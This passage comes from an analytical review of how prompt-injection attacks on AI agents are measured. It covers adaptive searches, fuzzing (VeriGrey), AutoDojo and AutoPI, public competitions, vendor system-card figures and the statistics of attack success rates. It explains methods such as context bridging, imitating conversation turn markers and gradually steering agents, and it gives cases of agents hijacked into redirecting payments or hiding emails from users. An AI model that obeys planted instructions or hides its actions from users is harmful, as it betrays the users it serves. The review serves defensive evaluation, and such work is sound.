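Ji and colleagues then tested whether attackers could exploit the flaws in tool and parameter control. They assumed that the attacker could predict the user's request, and had a language model rewrite AgentDojo's attacks to pursue the same goals using tools that the request would probably need. Another model checked whether each new version still served the attacker's goal, and sent it back for up to three revisions if it did not. This gave 949 adapted cases.

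They tried these on four defences: IsolateGPT, CaMeL, a tool filter that limits the agent to the tools a task seems to need, and LlamaFirewall, which uses a model to check whether the agent's actions fit the user's request. The last column gives the best result from any of AgentDojo's fixed templates against the same defence.

| Defence | ASR, original attack | ASR, adapted attack | Best ASR for a fixed template |
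|---|---|---|---|
| IsolateGPT | 0.48% | 1.91% | 0.79% |
| Tool filter | 1.05% | 3.06% | 6.84% |
| CaMeL | 0.95% | 1.90% | 1.69% |
| LlamaFirewall | 0.84% | 3.37% | 4.32% |

The adapted attacks succeeded about four times as often on IsolateGPT and LlamaFirewall and at least twice as often on the other two, but the absolute rates were small. On LlamaFirewall, success rose from 0.84% to 3.37% of 949 cases, or from about 8 cases to about 32.

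The choice of baseline also makes the improvement look larger. The rates for the original attack match those for the bare to-do note, one of AgentDojo's weakest templates. On LlamaFirewall and the tool filter, the template that poses as the user did better than the adapted attacks, even though it isn't adapted to the user's task. On CaMeL, the adapted attacks beat the best template by only 0.2 percentage points. Adapting the attack to the task clearly helped against only one of the four defenses, IsolateGPT.

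The scoring method also changed, because rewriting the attacks changed what they would do and AgentDojo's state checks no longer fitted. Instead of writing new checks for 949 cases, which would have taken a lot of manual work, Ji and colleagues had another language model decide which attacks succeeded. Model judges make mistakes. If this one wrongly passed just 1% of failed attempts, it would add about nine successes to the 949 cases, as many as the entire increase on CaMeL.

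### Whether logic-based attacks always succeed

Before running these tests, Ji and colleagues proposed that an attack on an architectural flaw "will succeed deterministically", meaning every time. If this were true, testers would need only one success to show that a defence was broken, and the 20 practice attempts in the earlier example would be plenty.

If the hypothesis refers to the whole attack, success rates between 1.9% and 3.4% do not fit it. The handwritten attacks' success rates of 4.5% against MELON and 5.4% against Task Shield, two defences that use models to audit the agent, do not fit it either.

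A weaker version of the hypothesis is more plausible. For an attack on IsolateGPT's parameter control to work, the user's task has to need a tool that the attacker can use, the model has to follow the planted text, and the defence has to let the resulting call through:

P(success) = P(usable tool in the plan) × P(model follows the text | usable tool) × P(defence allows the call | both).

Only the last term depends on a fixed rule. If IsolateGPT never checks the recipient of a planned payment, this term is 1. If 10% of tasks involve a usable tool and the model follows the text in 30% of those, the attack succeeds in 0.10 × 0.30 × 1 = 3% of cases, even though the defence fails every time the attack reaches it. Ji and colleagues did not measure these terms separately, so their results neither confirm nor rule out this version.

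It would not cover all four architectural flaws in any case. Judgement errors occur in checking models, which Ji and colleagues themselves describe as probabilistic. An attack on such a model may work often, but no fixed rule guarantees that it will.

The experiments also ran GPT-4o at temperature 0, where it nearly always picks the most probable next token. An attack that works once at this setting will usually work again on the same case. This helps with reproducing a result, but it does not mean the attack will work on other requests or in a product that uses a different temperature. The researchers' attack on isolation, which got planted text into IsolateGPT's planning model, was a single case study and has no success rate.

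### Why plain language suits attacks on closed agents

An attacker can write a plain-language attack without the target's weights because the target's own model turns the instructions into technical actions. *Silent Egress* compares this with server-side request forgery, an older attack in which an outsider makes a server send a network request by controlling some of the request's parameters. With an agent, the attacker can describe the desired result, and the model selects and formats the request. The attacker needs some idea of what the agent does and what would seem reasonable in that setting, but the product's public description is often enough.

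The same text may work on several models because developers train all of them to understand ordinary language and follow instructions. Chao and colleagues gave this reason for the better transfer of PAIR's jailbreaks. The high success rates for *STAC* on seven of eight agents also suggest transfer, since every agent faced the same tool chains and prepared conversations. But the attacking model then adapted its final requests to each agent's replies, so these rates reflect both transfer and adaptation to each agent. The competition attacks that worked on Qwen but on no closed model are evidence against easy transfer. Plain language probably improves an attacker's chances on an unfamiliar model, though how much depends on the model.

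A logic-based attack can also look like legitimate work. If a colleague writes "please send the letter to our accountant", the assistant should perhaps do it. But a stranger can write the same sentence with a different address. The two messages may be equally polite and relevant. They differ in whether the sender has the right to ask, which the assistant cannot learn from the wording.

Jiang and colleagues report that agents typically reject blunt commands to ignore their instructions because such commands are unrelated to the task. Their attacks therefore connect the attacker's goal to the user's through plausible intermediate steps. In a slower variant, product descriptions that each look like normal advertising gradually shift a shopping agent's focus from the low prices the user wanted to particular brands.

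Filters have trouble with such text. Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors that classify text as safe or unsafe. Their search, which used the detector's confidence score as feedback, succeeded in over 90% of cases against three detectors and 71% against the fourth. Many of the successful texts were not obviously harmful, and a detector strict enough to block them would also have blocked honest messages more often. Blocking known phrases also helps little because, as David C points out, an attacker can rephrase an attack in endless ways.

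A defender can look at the agent's actions instead. *Structural Representations for Cross-Attack Generalization in AI Agent Threat Detection* (Iyer, 2026) compared two small detectors on 2,500 synthetic records of agent runs, half of them malicious. One relied largely on language, such as suspicious phrases, along with the types of tool used. The other used only the sequence of steps in the run, such as a user message, a tool call, its arguments, and a result. Iyer trained each detector without one family of attacks and then tested it on that family.

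The measure was AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest run. Guessing gives 0.5. On attacks that redirect the agent's tools, the structural detector scored 0.85 and the language detector scored 0.39, which is worse than guessing. On social engineering attacks, which rely on persuasion, the language detector scored 0.78 and the structural detector scored 0.67.

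Iyer acknowledges that the records were synthetic and that no attacker adapted to the detectors. The structural detector also does not use tool names or argument values, so its good scores may partly reflect how the synthetic attacks were generated. It could not have caught the redirected refund on IsolateGPT if the agent made the same number of calls as in an honest run, because the two records would differ only in the account that received the money.

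## How knowledge, feedback and effort change the measured success rate

A few experiments change one assumption about the attacker and keep the others fixed. But the largest reported increases in attack success rate (ASR) usually come from changing several at once, such as what the attacker knows, what they see after each attempt and how long they keep trying.

### Static and adaptive attacks

A static test uses the same prewritten attack texts against every target. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the target and its defences. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tried adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

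All the attacks repeat the same loop, in which the attacker writes candidate texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results, and uses the best ones to write the next batch. One version uses gradients, another uses reinforcement learning to train a language model that writes attacks, a third uses evolutionary search, and in the fourth, people write the attacks. For each defence, the researchers picked the version they thought most likely to work.

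Two of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers to separate trusted text from outside text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Their ASR on AgentDojo rose from as low as 1% under static attacks to over 95% under the evolutionary search. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, did little better. Its ASR on AgentDojo was 2% under static attacks and 96% under the search.

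The increase from 1% to 95% reflects both more effort and more information, because the static attacker had fixed texts and no feedback, while the search learned from every attempt. The result does not show how much each contributed, but this does not matter for the researchers' purpose of finding out whether the defences could be broken at all. The researchers warn against ranking the 12 defences by these numbers, because they tested each one in the setup used in its own paper.

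Their test of MELON comes closer to isolating the effect of the attacker's knowledge. MELON compares two runs of the agent, only one of which includes the user's request. A search given no information about this defence succeeded in 76% of cases, because some of its texts happened to trigger the tool calls only in the run with the request. When the researchers gave the search MELON's paper and code, it succeeded in 95%. Secrecy therefore accounted for about 19 of the uninformed search's 24 failures per 100 cases.

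### Public competitions

Human attackers can also adapt to defences. Nasr and colleagues held an online competition with over 500 participants, who produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. These are counts, not success rates, so they do not show which defence was hardest to beat.

On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time with less information about the target. A scenario counted as broken if any one participant broke it, so the comparison is weak evidence that a typical human attacker does better than the search.

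*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes another competition, which lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. The scenarios covered programming agents, agents that operate a computer through its screen, and agents that call tools such as email.

Each scenario was a saved conversation that stopped where the agent reads outside content. In one, a user asks for her urgent emails, and the attacker controls part of a marketing message in the inbox. The attacker wants the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, the attack succeeded only if the agent did the harmful act and hid it from the user. A program checked the tool calls, and a language model judged whether the final reply revealed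 the attack.

Participants saw the whole conversation before writing the injection, knew the exact tool call they needed, and could see which tools the agent had used so far, though not the full tool definitions. They also saw the agent's response to every attempt. A stranger emailing someone else's assistant would have none of this information. However, the agent had only one turn to act, so participants could not build up an attack over a long conversation.

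The participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes accumulated steadily throughout, with no sign that participants were running out of working attacks.

The 3.2% depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack, read the agent's response, and ask for a verdict only if it looked promising. They asked for 67,634 verdicts, and 12.8% of those were successes. A participant who experiments a lot before submitting lowers the published rate, even though the models are no safer.

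Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, because the participants knew more than real attackers usually would. But a better attacker with the same information can exceed that bound, and an OpenAI model trained to write injections already has. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found more working attacks than the human participants did on scenarios from this competition.

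### Grey-box fuzzing

In an ordinary black-box test, the attacker learns little from a failed attempt. Grey-box fuzzing makes failed attempts more useful by keeping each input that triggers new behaviour as a seed, or starting point, for further variations.

*VeriGrey*, by Zhang and colleagues, looks for new behaviour in the agent's tool calls. Suppose three injected emails all fail to make an email assistant forward a letter. With two of them, the assistant lists the inbox, opens the injected email and writes a summary. With the other, it also opens the email that has the letter attached, then stops. A black-box tester sees only three failures, but *VeriGrey* keeps the injected email that caused the extra step and works on it further.

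The program adds one variation of a seed if the seed triggered a new tool, another if it triggered a new pair of consecutive tool calls, and another if it triggered a new overall sequence of calls. A language model then receives the failed text and the tool calls that followed it, analyzes what went wrong, and writes a new version.

*VeriGrey* also uses "context bridging", which presents the attacker's goal as a step that the user's task requires. For instance, if the user has asked for a bug fix, the attacking model might write that the fix depends on reading a secret file. Writing this injection requires knowing or guessing the user's task, but not seeing any tool calls.

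Zhang and colleagues compared *VeriGrey* with a black-box fuzzer on AgentDojo. They built the black-box fuzzer themselves, modelled on an earlier program whose code was not public. For each of the 97 user tasks, each fuzzer could run the agent up to 100 times and had 8.7 injection tasks to achieve on average. The score was the share of injection tasks that succeeded at least once:

| Model | Black-box fuzzer | *VeriGrey* | Difference in percentage points |
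|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.6% | 81.7% | 14.1 |

The *VeriGrey* paper's summary reports "33% additional efficacy" with GPT-4.1, meaning 33 percentage points. In relative terms, *VeriGrey* succeeded at 88% more injection tasks than the black-box fuzzer. The summary uses the most favourable result, since the gain was smaller with the other two models.

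It would be natural to credit these gains to the grey-box feedback, but the black-box fuzzer lacked context bridging too. The researchers therefore switched off each feature separately with GPT-4.1. Their results fit into a small table:

| | Without tool-call feedback | With tool-call feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without context bridging | 37.7% | 44.0% |
| With context bridging | 59.6% | 70.7% |

Removing the feedback from the full program lowers the success rate by 11.1 points, and removing context bridging lowers it by 26.7. (The paper prints 25.8 for the second drop, which does not match its own figures.) The top-left figure comes from the separate black-box fuzzer, which gives the attacking model somewhat different instructions, so comparisons with it are approximate. But most of the advantage seems to come from linking the attack to the user's task, which a black-box attacker who guesses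 the task could also do.

Feedback mattered most on the hardest injection tasks, where removing it lowered the score by 21.7 points, compared with 9 to 10 points on the others. Hard tasks tend to need several tool calls in a row, so a trace is more likely to show that an attempt partly succeeded.

### Learning from each attempt

Wallace and colleagues found that an attacking model succeeded on a higher share of problems when it saw the target's response to each attack before writing the next than when it used the same number of queries on independent attacks. They counted a problem as a success if at least one attack worked. The advantage of writing attacks in sequence grew with the number of queries.

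In this experiment, the attacker's feedback after each query included the target's full run, its token probabilities and comments from other models acting as judges. Wallace and colleagues call this black-box access because the attacker never sees the target's weights. A customer of a commercial agent would usually see less, and might gain less from making queries in sequence.

GPT-Red learned from this kind of feedback during training. OpenAI trained it together with a varied group of defending models. It was rewarded for successful attacks, and the defenders were rewarded for resisting them and finishing their tasks. GPT-Red could change either one tool response, such as a search result, or a few unimportant files. It usually saw the user's latest message and the original content it was going to replace.

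### One injection for many requests

The attacker in *AutoDojo* has much less information. It does not know what the user will ask, which defence the agent has, or how the agent reacts to an injection. It can write in one place that the agent will read, such as a hotel review or a bill, and it learns only how often the injection worked. *AutoDojo* describes this as realistic for an attacker who redirects payments, who can count the payments that arrive but not the attempts that failed.

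The injection has to work for many different requests. If C is a set of user requests that lead the agent to read the same text, the score of an injection x is

S(x) = the number of requests in C for which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

A language model receives a ranked list of earlier injections with their scores, suggests why some did better than others, and writes a new one. The starting list contains existing attacks, including AgentDojo's strongest template. Each of the six rounds tests the new injection on every request in the set C, so ten requests would take 60 runs of the agent.

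The researchers tested ten defences on five models. These are some of the results for GPT-4o-mini on 389 cases from the banking, Slack and travel domains:

| Defence | ASR, static attack | ASR, *AutoDojo* | User tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
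| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

Adapting the attack clearly helped against PIGuard, DataFilter and ProtectAI, which filter the text the agent reads. It helped much less against DRIFT and Progent, and not at all against CaMeL, all of which restrict what the agent can do. However, with CaMeL the agent could complete only about a quarter of its ordinary tasks.

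With no defence, the adaptive attack did worse than the static one, partly because *AutoDojo* has to return a new injection even if a template from its starting list works better. A real attacker could use whichever worked best. An adaptive test can therefore underestimate the risk, and testers should report the static result next to it.

Nasr and colleagues also tested PIGuard, and their search succeeded against it in 71% of cases. Unlike *AutoDojo*'s attacker, that search received PIGuard's confidence score after each attempt. The two studies also had very different budgets, so the difference between 28% and 71% can't be attributed to the score alone.

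In *AutoDojo*, by contrast, giving the attacking model more information lowered the ASR from 28.0% to 23.4%. The researchers told the model why each injection had failed and gave it internal information about the defence, including PIGuard's scores. When told that PIGuard was blocking its injections, the model wrote texts aimed at getting past the filter, but these were worse at making the agent act. Another attacking model might use the same information better. The researchers ran each test only once, so part of the drop could be due to chance.

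Extra effort made little difference within the range tested. Against PIGuard, the attack success rate was 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Most of the gain after the sixth round came from the travel domain. The process starts from attacks that other researchers had already refined, so much of the effort came before the first round.

The user's request had a larger effect. Against PIGuard, the attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user had specified the action and all its details, and in 54.2% when the user had left the action to outside content, for instance by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. The 54.2% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 24 cases, based on four user tasks. But it supports the argument by Wang and colleagues that tests with few requests that leave the action to outside content make defences look better than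 they are.

### An attacker who knows the request

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) assumes a much better-informed attacker. The attacker knows the user's exact request and writes a separate injection for each one. After every attempt, it learns whether the attack worked and sees a transcript of the agent's tool calls, tool results and visible replies. It does not see the model's weights, token scores, system prompt or hidden reasoning, and it is not told which defences are in place.

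*AutoPI* draws on a catalogue of 132 ways to construct an injection, such as claiming authority, imitating an error message or switching to another language. It first tries AgentDojo's strongest template. If that fails, a language model writes one injection for each entry in the catalogue, and then up to three revisions of each one that failed:

1 + 132 + (3 × 132) = 529 attempts.

Another version skips the catalogue and repeatedly rewrites the template, for up to 601 attempts. Both versions stop after the first successful attempt. The success rate is the share of scenarios (pairs of a user task and an injection task) in which at least one attempt worked.

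On AgentDojo, with the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B as the target, the template alone broke 10.4% of scenarios. The catalogue version broke 24.4% after 133 attempts and 42.9% after 529. The rewriting version broke 67.0% after 529 attempts and 68.2% after 601. How the attacker used the attempts therefore mattered about as much as their number.

The less successful version may still be more useful to a developer. Its successful attacks used 31 of the catalogue's 34 broader techniques, while the rewriting version's used 20. Training a model on the rewriting version's attacks would therefore prepare it for a narrower range of threats.

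Damianakis and Psounis also ran *AutoDojo* against the same target. In the three domains both programs support, *AutoDojo* broke at most 62.2% of scenarios, compared with 73.6% for the catalogue version of *AutoPI* and 86.9% for the rewriting version. *AutoDojo* used about three times as much computation as the catalogue version. *AutoPI*'s higher success rates would be expected if knowing the request helps the attacker, but they could also result from its access to the transcript or from differences in how the two programs search.

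A test in *AutoDojo* comes closer to isolating the advantage of attacking one user task at a time. When the attacker learned the outcome for each task separately and could tailor its injection to that task, the attack success rate against PIGuard in the travel domain rose from 8.6% to 15.7%.

The choice of target can matter far more than the attacker's knowledge, feedback or effort. Damianakis and Psounis ran the same attacks on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 in 97 scenarios. The template succeeded in four. The catalogue version ran the agent about 44,500 times and succeeded in six, or 6.2%. Rival attackers succeeded in four or five, so the ASR "between 20% and 50% higher" reported in the paper's summary is a difference of one or two scenarios.

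### Effort before the first attempt

A count of attempts leaves out any work the attacker did beforehand. Damianakis and Psounis compared *AutoPI* with two attackers that had prepared in advance. Climbing the Hill is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write injections against a series of increasingly resistant targets. PIMiner builds a library of attack strategies, and for this comparison it did so by practising on AgentDojo against Qwen3.6-35B itself.

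Climbing the Hill broke 42.6% of scenarios on the first attempt, and PIMiner broke 31.9%. *AutoPI*'s catalogue version needed 529 attempts to match Climbing the Hill's first-attempt rate. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that training Climbing the Hill would take at least 78 hours on one of their GPUs, so it does not represent a casual attacker even though it needs few attempts.

They therefore compared the attackers at equal total computation, including training. Climbing the Hill reached a success rate of 84.1% with 41 attempts, *AutoPI*'s rewriting version 68.2% with up to 601, and PIMiner 57.3% with 32. Training is worthwhile when an attacker can reuse the result against many targets. The computation per target could therefore be small for an attacker like GPT-Red, even though Wallace and colleagues describe its training as the largest safety training run on record.

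The same applies to the stranger who gets 20 practice attempts on a copy of the email assistant. The stranger could achieve much more with those attempts by downloading a trained attacker that someone else has published than by writing attacks by hand.

### Results that developers publish

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish prompt injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The companies use different tests and assumptions, and they change their tests between models.

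In February 2026, Anthropic published results for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent that operates a computer through its screen. According to VentureBeat, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. With 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. The single-attempt figure alone would therefore greatly understate the risk from a persistent attacker.

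Digital Applied (2026) reports a success rate for adaptive attacks on programming tasks of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5, released in June, and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. Attackers had 200 attempts per scenario. The meaning of the 0.41% depends on whether it is a share of attempts or of scenarios. If 0.41% of attempts succeeded, there were 0.82 successes per scenario on average, and many scenarios might have been broken. If 0.41% of scenarios were broken, the agent resisted the attacks in almost all of them. Either way, the figure can't be compared with the 78.6% for Opus 4.6, because programming and operating a screen are different tasks.

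Anthropic also reported in June that Mythos 5, the related model released alongside Fable 5, had the lowest attack success rate so far on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that hosted the public competition. Damianakis and Psounis note that Anthropic and Google test their models by replaying a fixed set of attacks from that competition. This is a static test, even though people originally wrote the attacks adaptively. The organisers also gave each developer the attacks that had worked on its models, so the developer could have trained later models on some of them.

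Anthropic warns about fixed sets of attacks for the same reason in its more recent system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Damianakis and Psounis. Anthropic deliberately assumes a generous threat model in its adaptive tests of programming and computer use.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 had a low failure rate when the attacker typed instructions directly into the chat and a higher one when the instructions arrived through tools and outside content. The higher rate is more relevant to a company that uses GPT-5.6 to read email. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, so a test with GPT-Red or a similar attacker may produce a lower failure rate than a test with a different attacker.

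Google has long assumed that attackers do not know the user's conversation. Its *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains that an injection must therefore work across many conversation histories, much as in *AutoDojo*. In 2025, SecurityWeek reported Google's results for TAP, the black-box search that Hofer and colleagues later used. In an email scenario, TAP succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

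Damianakis and Psounis describe a test from Google's 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon. An automated, adaptive attacker with 150 attempts per scenario broke 40% of a set of tool-use scenarios on Gemini 3.8 Flash. When Google restricted the attacker to one technique, imitating the markers that separate turns in a conversation, the attacker broke 64%. The unrestricted attacker could also use this technique but evidently did not use it enough. Even an adaptive test with many attempts can therefore miss a serious weakness if the attacker spends too many of them on less effective techniques.

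### Which results can be compared

Each row of the table changes one main assumption. The two results in a row come from the same study.

| Assumption changed | Test | What the rate counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static attack to adaptive search | Nasr and colleagues, Spotlighting | Cases | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Defence unknown to known | Nasr and colleagues, MELON | Cases | 76% | 95% |
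| No tool-call feedback to feedback | Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | Goals achieved at least once | 59.6% | 70.7% |
| No context bridging to bridging | Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | Goals achieved at least once | 44.0% | 70.7% |
| Success count only to detailed feedback | *AutoDojo*, GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard | Cases in which the final injection works | 28.0% | 23.4% |
| 2 rounds to 12 | *AutoDojo*, GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard | Cases in which the final injection works | 26.0% | 30.8% |
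| 1 attempt to 529 | Damianakis and Psounis, Qwen3.6-35B | Scenarios broken at least once | 10.4% | 42.9% |
| 1 attempt to 529 | Damianakis and Psounis, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Scenarios broken at least once | 4.1% | 6.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Dziemian and colleagues | Attempts | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| 1 attempt to 200 | Claude Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | Success within the allowed attempts | 17.8% | 78.6% |

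The rows for MELON, *VeriGrey* and *AutoDojo* give the best estimates of how much a single assumption changes the success rate, each for one model and one setup. The Spotlighting row cannot separate the effects of effort and feedback, because both changed together. In the two rows from Damianakis and Psounis, the later attempts also benefit from feedback that the first attempt lacked.

The competition's success rates are per attempt, so they cannot be compared with those of *AutoPI*, which are per scenario. *AutoPI*'s catalogue version broke about 406 scenarios on Qwen3.6-35B in roughly 305,000 attempts. That is 42.9% of the scenarios but only 0.13% of the attempts, partly because the program stops after its first success in each scenario. A per-attempt rate would make one of the more successful attacks in the table appear to be the weakest.

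The 28.0% from *AutoDojo* and the 70.7% from *VeriGrey* are not comparable either, although both papers use AgentDojo. *AutoDojo* tests one final injection on many requests against a defended agent, whereas *VeriGrey* counts any success in up to 100 runs against an undefended one. They also use different models and domains. The drop from 78.6% to 6.2% between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 5.5 does not measure Anthropic's progress, because their rows involve different tasks and attackers.

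## What a successful attack shows and what a failed one shows

If a tester's email gets a commercial assistant to forward a confidential letter, the assistant is vulnerable. If the email fails, the assistant may be secure, or a different email might have worked. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) describes this asymmetry for computer security in general. Observation can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure, because a successful attack may still come. Herley mentions using a six-character password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which neither proves the password safe nor refutes a prediction that an attacker will one day guess it.

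A verified success proves that a vulnerability exists under the stated assumptions, and stronger attackers can exploit it too. Suppose a stranger uses an email to obtain the letter without knowing the assistant's tools, system prompt or weights. A former colleague with the setup notes or an engineer with the weights could send the same email, even if their own methods would have found nothing. But if the engineer used the weights to find the email, its success shows that the assistant can fail, not that the stranger would have found the email alone.

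If a stronger attacker tried every possible attack and failed, a weaker attacker would fail too. Real testers try only a tiny sample of the emails they could send, so a failure is evidence only about the attacks in that sample and others like them.

Herley also separates assumptions about what attackers cannot do from assumptions about what they can. For example, a single leak would refute the assumption that outsiders cannot learn the assistant's system prompt, but no observation could refute the assumption that some attacker already knows it. A cautious tester can therefore keep adding attacker abilities to the threat model without finding evidence against them, and Herley warns that defenders then have no systematic way to rank their measures. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that security claims should improve through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. On this view, a successful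 attack is useful because it forces the seller to narrow a broad claim about the assistant.

### What zero successes can rule out

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts on the email assistant and none succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the result would have only a 5% probability:

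(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

If about 300 attempts all fail, the tester can rule out success rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of this limit, which is higher for smaller tests. For 43 failures in 43 attempts, the exact calculation gives 6.7%, and *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) reports 8.2% using a slightly more cautious method.

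The bound applies only to attacks drawn the same way as those tested. If all 300 emails came from a list of old templates, the result is weak evidence about an attacker who writes new ones. For this reason, defences whose own papers reported attack success rates near 1% later failed against adaptive attacks. The result also provides no evidence about a hidden backdoor whose trigger none of the emails contained.

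The attempts also have to be independent. Suppose the tester used 30 scenarios and ran each one ten times. If the assistant always does the same thing in a given scenario, the 300 runs contain only 30 separate results, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 9.5%.

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a simple filter, a language model that removes suspicious instructions from tool results before the agent reads them. With GPT-4o as the agent, the filter lowered the ASR on AgentDojo's 949 cases from 57.7% to zero. If the cases were independent, the upper bound on the true ASR would be about 0.3%, but every case used the same template, which poses as an urgent message from the user. The researchers argued that the benchmark's attacks were too weak, not that prompt injection was solved, and proposed a harder test that uses adaptive attacks when the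 standard ones fail.

### Repeated attempts and uneven scenarios

A small chance per attempt can become a large risk when an attacker keeps trying. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt independently has a p = 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of k = 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. The test with 300 failures could not rule out a success rate just under 1%, so it also could not rule out that an attacker with 100 attempts would usually succeed.

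Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak, and none of the 50 answers counted as harmful. Then they sampled 100 answers to each request without changing its wording. Another language model, applying their strictest criteria, found at least one harmful answer for half the requests. An informal check by hand gave about 42%. A less than 1% chance that any given answer is harmful would be enough to explain both results.

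The formula assumes that every scenario is equally vulnerable. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of succeeding on each attempt in half the scenarios and no chance in the rest, so the average ASR is 5%. After ten attempts, it will have succeeded at least once in 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% of the vulnerable scenarios, or about 33% of all scenarios. Putting the 5% average into the formula gives 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. The error grows with more attempts. After 100, the true figure is about 50%, but the formula gives over 99%.

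Two model settings with the same average attack success rate can offer very different protection against a persistent attacker. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Comparison requires valid measurement* by sampling Llama 2's answers to 100 harmful requests at different temperatures, or levels of randomness. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose steadily with temperature. At higher temperatures, some requests became less likely to succeed, while many others went from almost no chance to a small one. Those small chances hardly affected the average, but they made at least one success in 49 attempts much more likely.

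Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their later attempts may be better than their first. An attacker gains nothing by resending the same email to an agent that always responds the same way. The formula is only a starting point in both cases, so testers should measure success after different numbers of attempts if they have the resources.

### How GPT-5 can have rates of both 5% and 30%

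Hofer and colleagues reported that task-universal TAP had an ASR of 4.7% on GPT-5 but succeeded within four attempts on 30% of task pairs. These figures seem inconsistent, because four attempts with an average success rate of 5% could succeed on at most 4 × 5% = 20% of pairs, even if no two successes fell on the same pair.

The two results appear to contradict each other because the measures use different units. Hofer and colleagues calculate the ASR over individual runs of the agent. For the other measure, which they call Success@4, an attempt is a whole cycle in which the search produces an injection and the researchers then run it six times. Four attempts therefore involve up to 4 × 6 = 24 runs per task pair. They do not explain how they combine the six runs, but the natural reading is that one success among them is enough. The limit then becomes 24 × 4.7%, which is over 100%, so the two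 results are consistent.

The successes were also unevenly spread across the 80 task pairs. Each pair was run 24 times, for 1,920 runs in total, so an ASR of 4.7% means about 90 successes, and these came from only 24 pairs. If every pair had been equally vulnerable, about 55 of them (69%) would have had at least one success.

TAP's single-task version had almost the same ASR, 4.5%, but succeeded at least once on only about 14% of pairs. It worked in roughly 8 of 24 runs on the pairs it broke, compared with about 4 of 24 for the task-universal version. The ASR might matter most to a user who faces a single email, while a seller who wants to know how many kinds of request are vulnerable learns more from Success@4.

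### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing ASRs. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and each test must measure its own quantity accurately. In their medical analogy, nobody would judge a new drug by comparing its two-year survival rate with an old drug's three-year rate, even if both figures were exact.

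Researchers often make this kind of mistake when they test language models. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported success rates of 89% for a new jailbreak and 31% for GCG, the gradient method. The new jailbreak was scored on the best of 392 answers to each request, and GCG on only one. If each answer had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed about 98% of the time, so the comparison does not show that the new method was better.

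Changing the number of attempts can even reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared two jailbreaks on the open-weight model Vicuna. One repeatedly rewrites the request, and it succeeded on 64% of requests when allowed five separate searches. The other puts the request in a fictional story, and it succeeded on 32% with one answer each. The researchers then limited both methods to five answers per request, which left the rewriting method with a single search. The rewriting method's rate fell to 16%, and the story method's rose to 66%.

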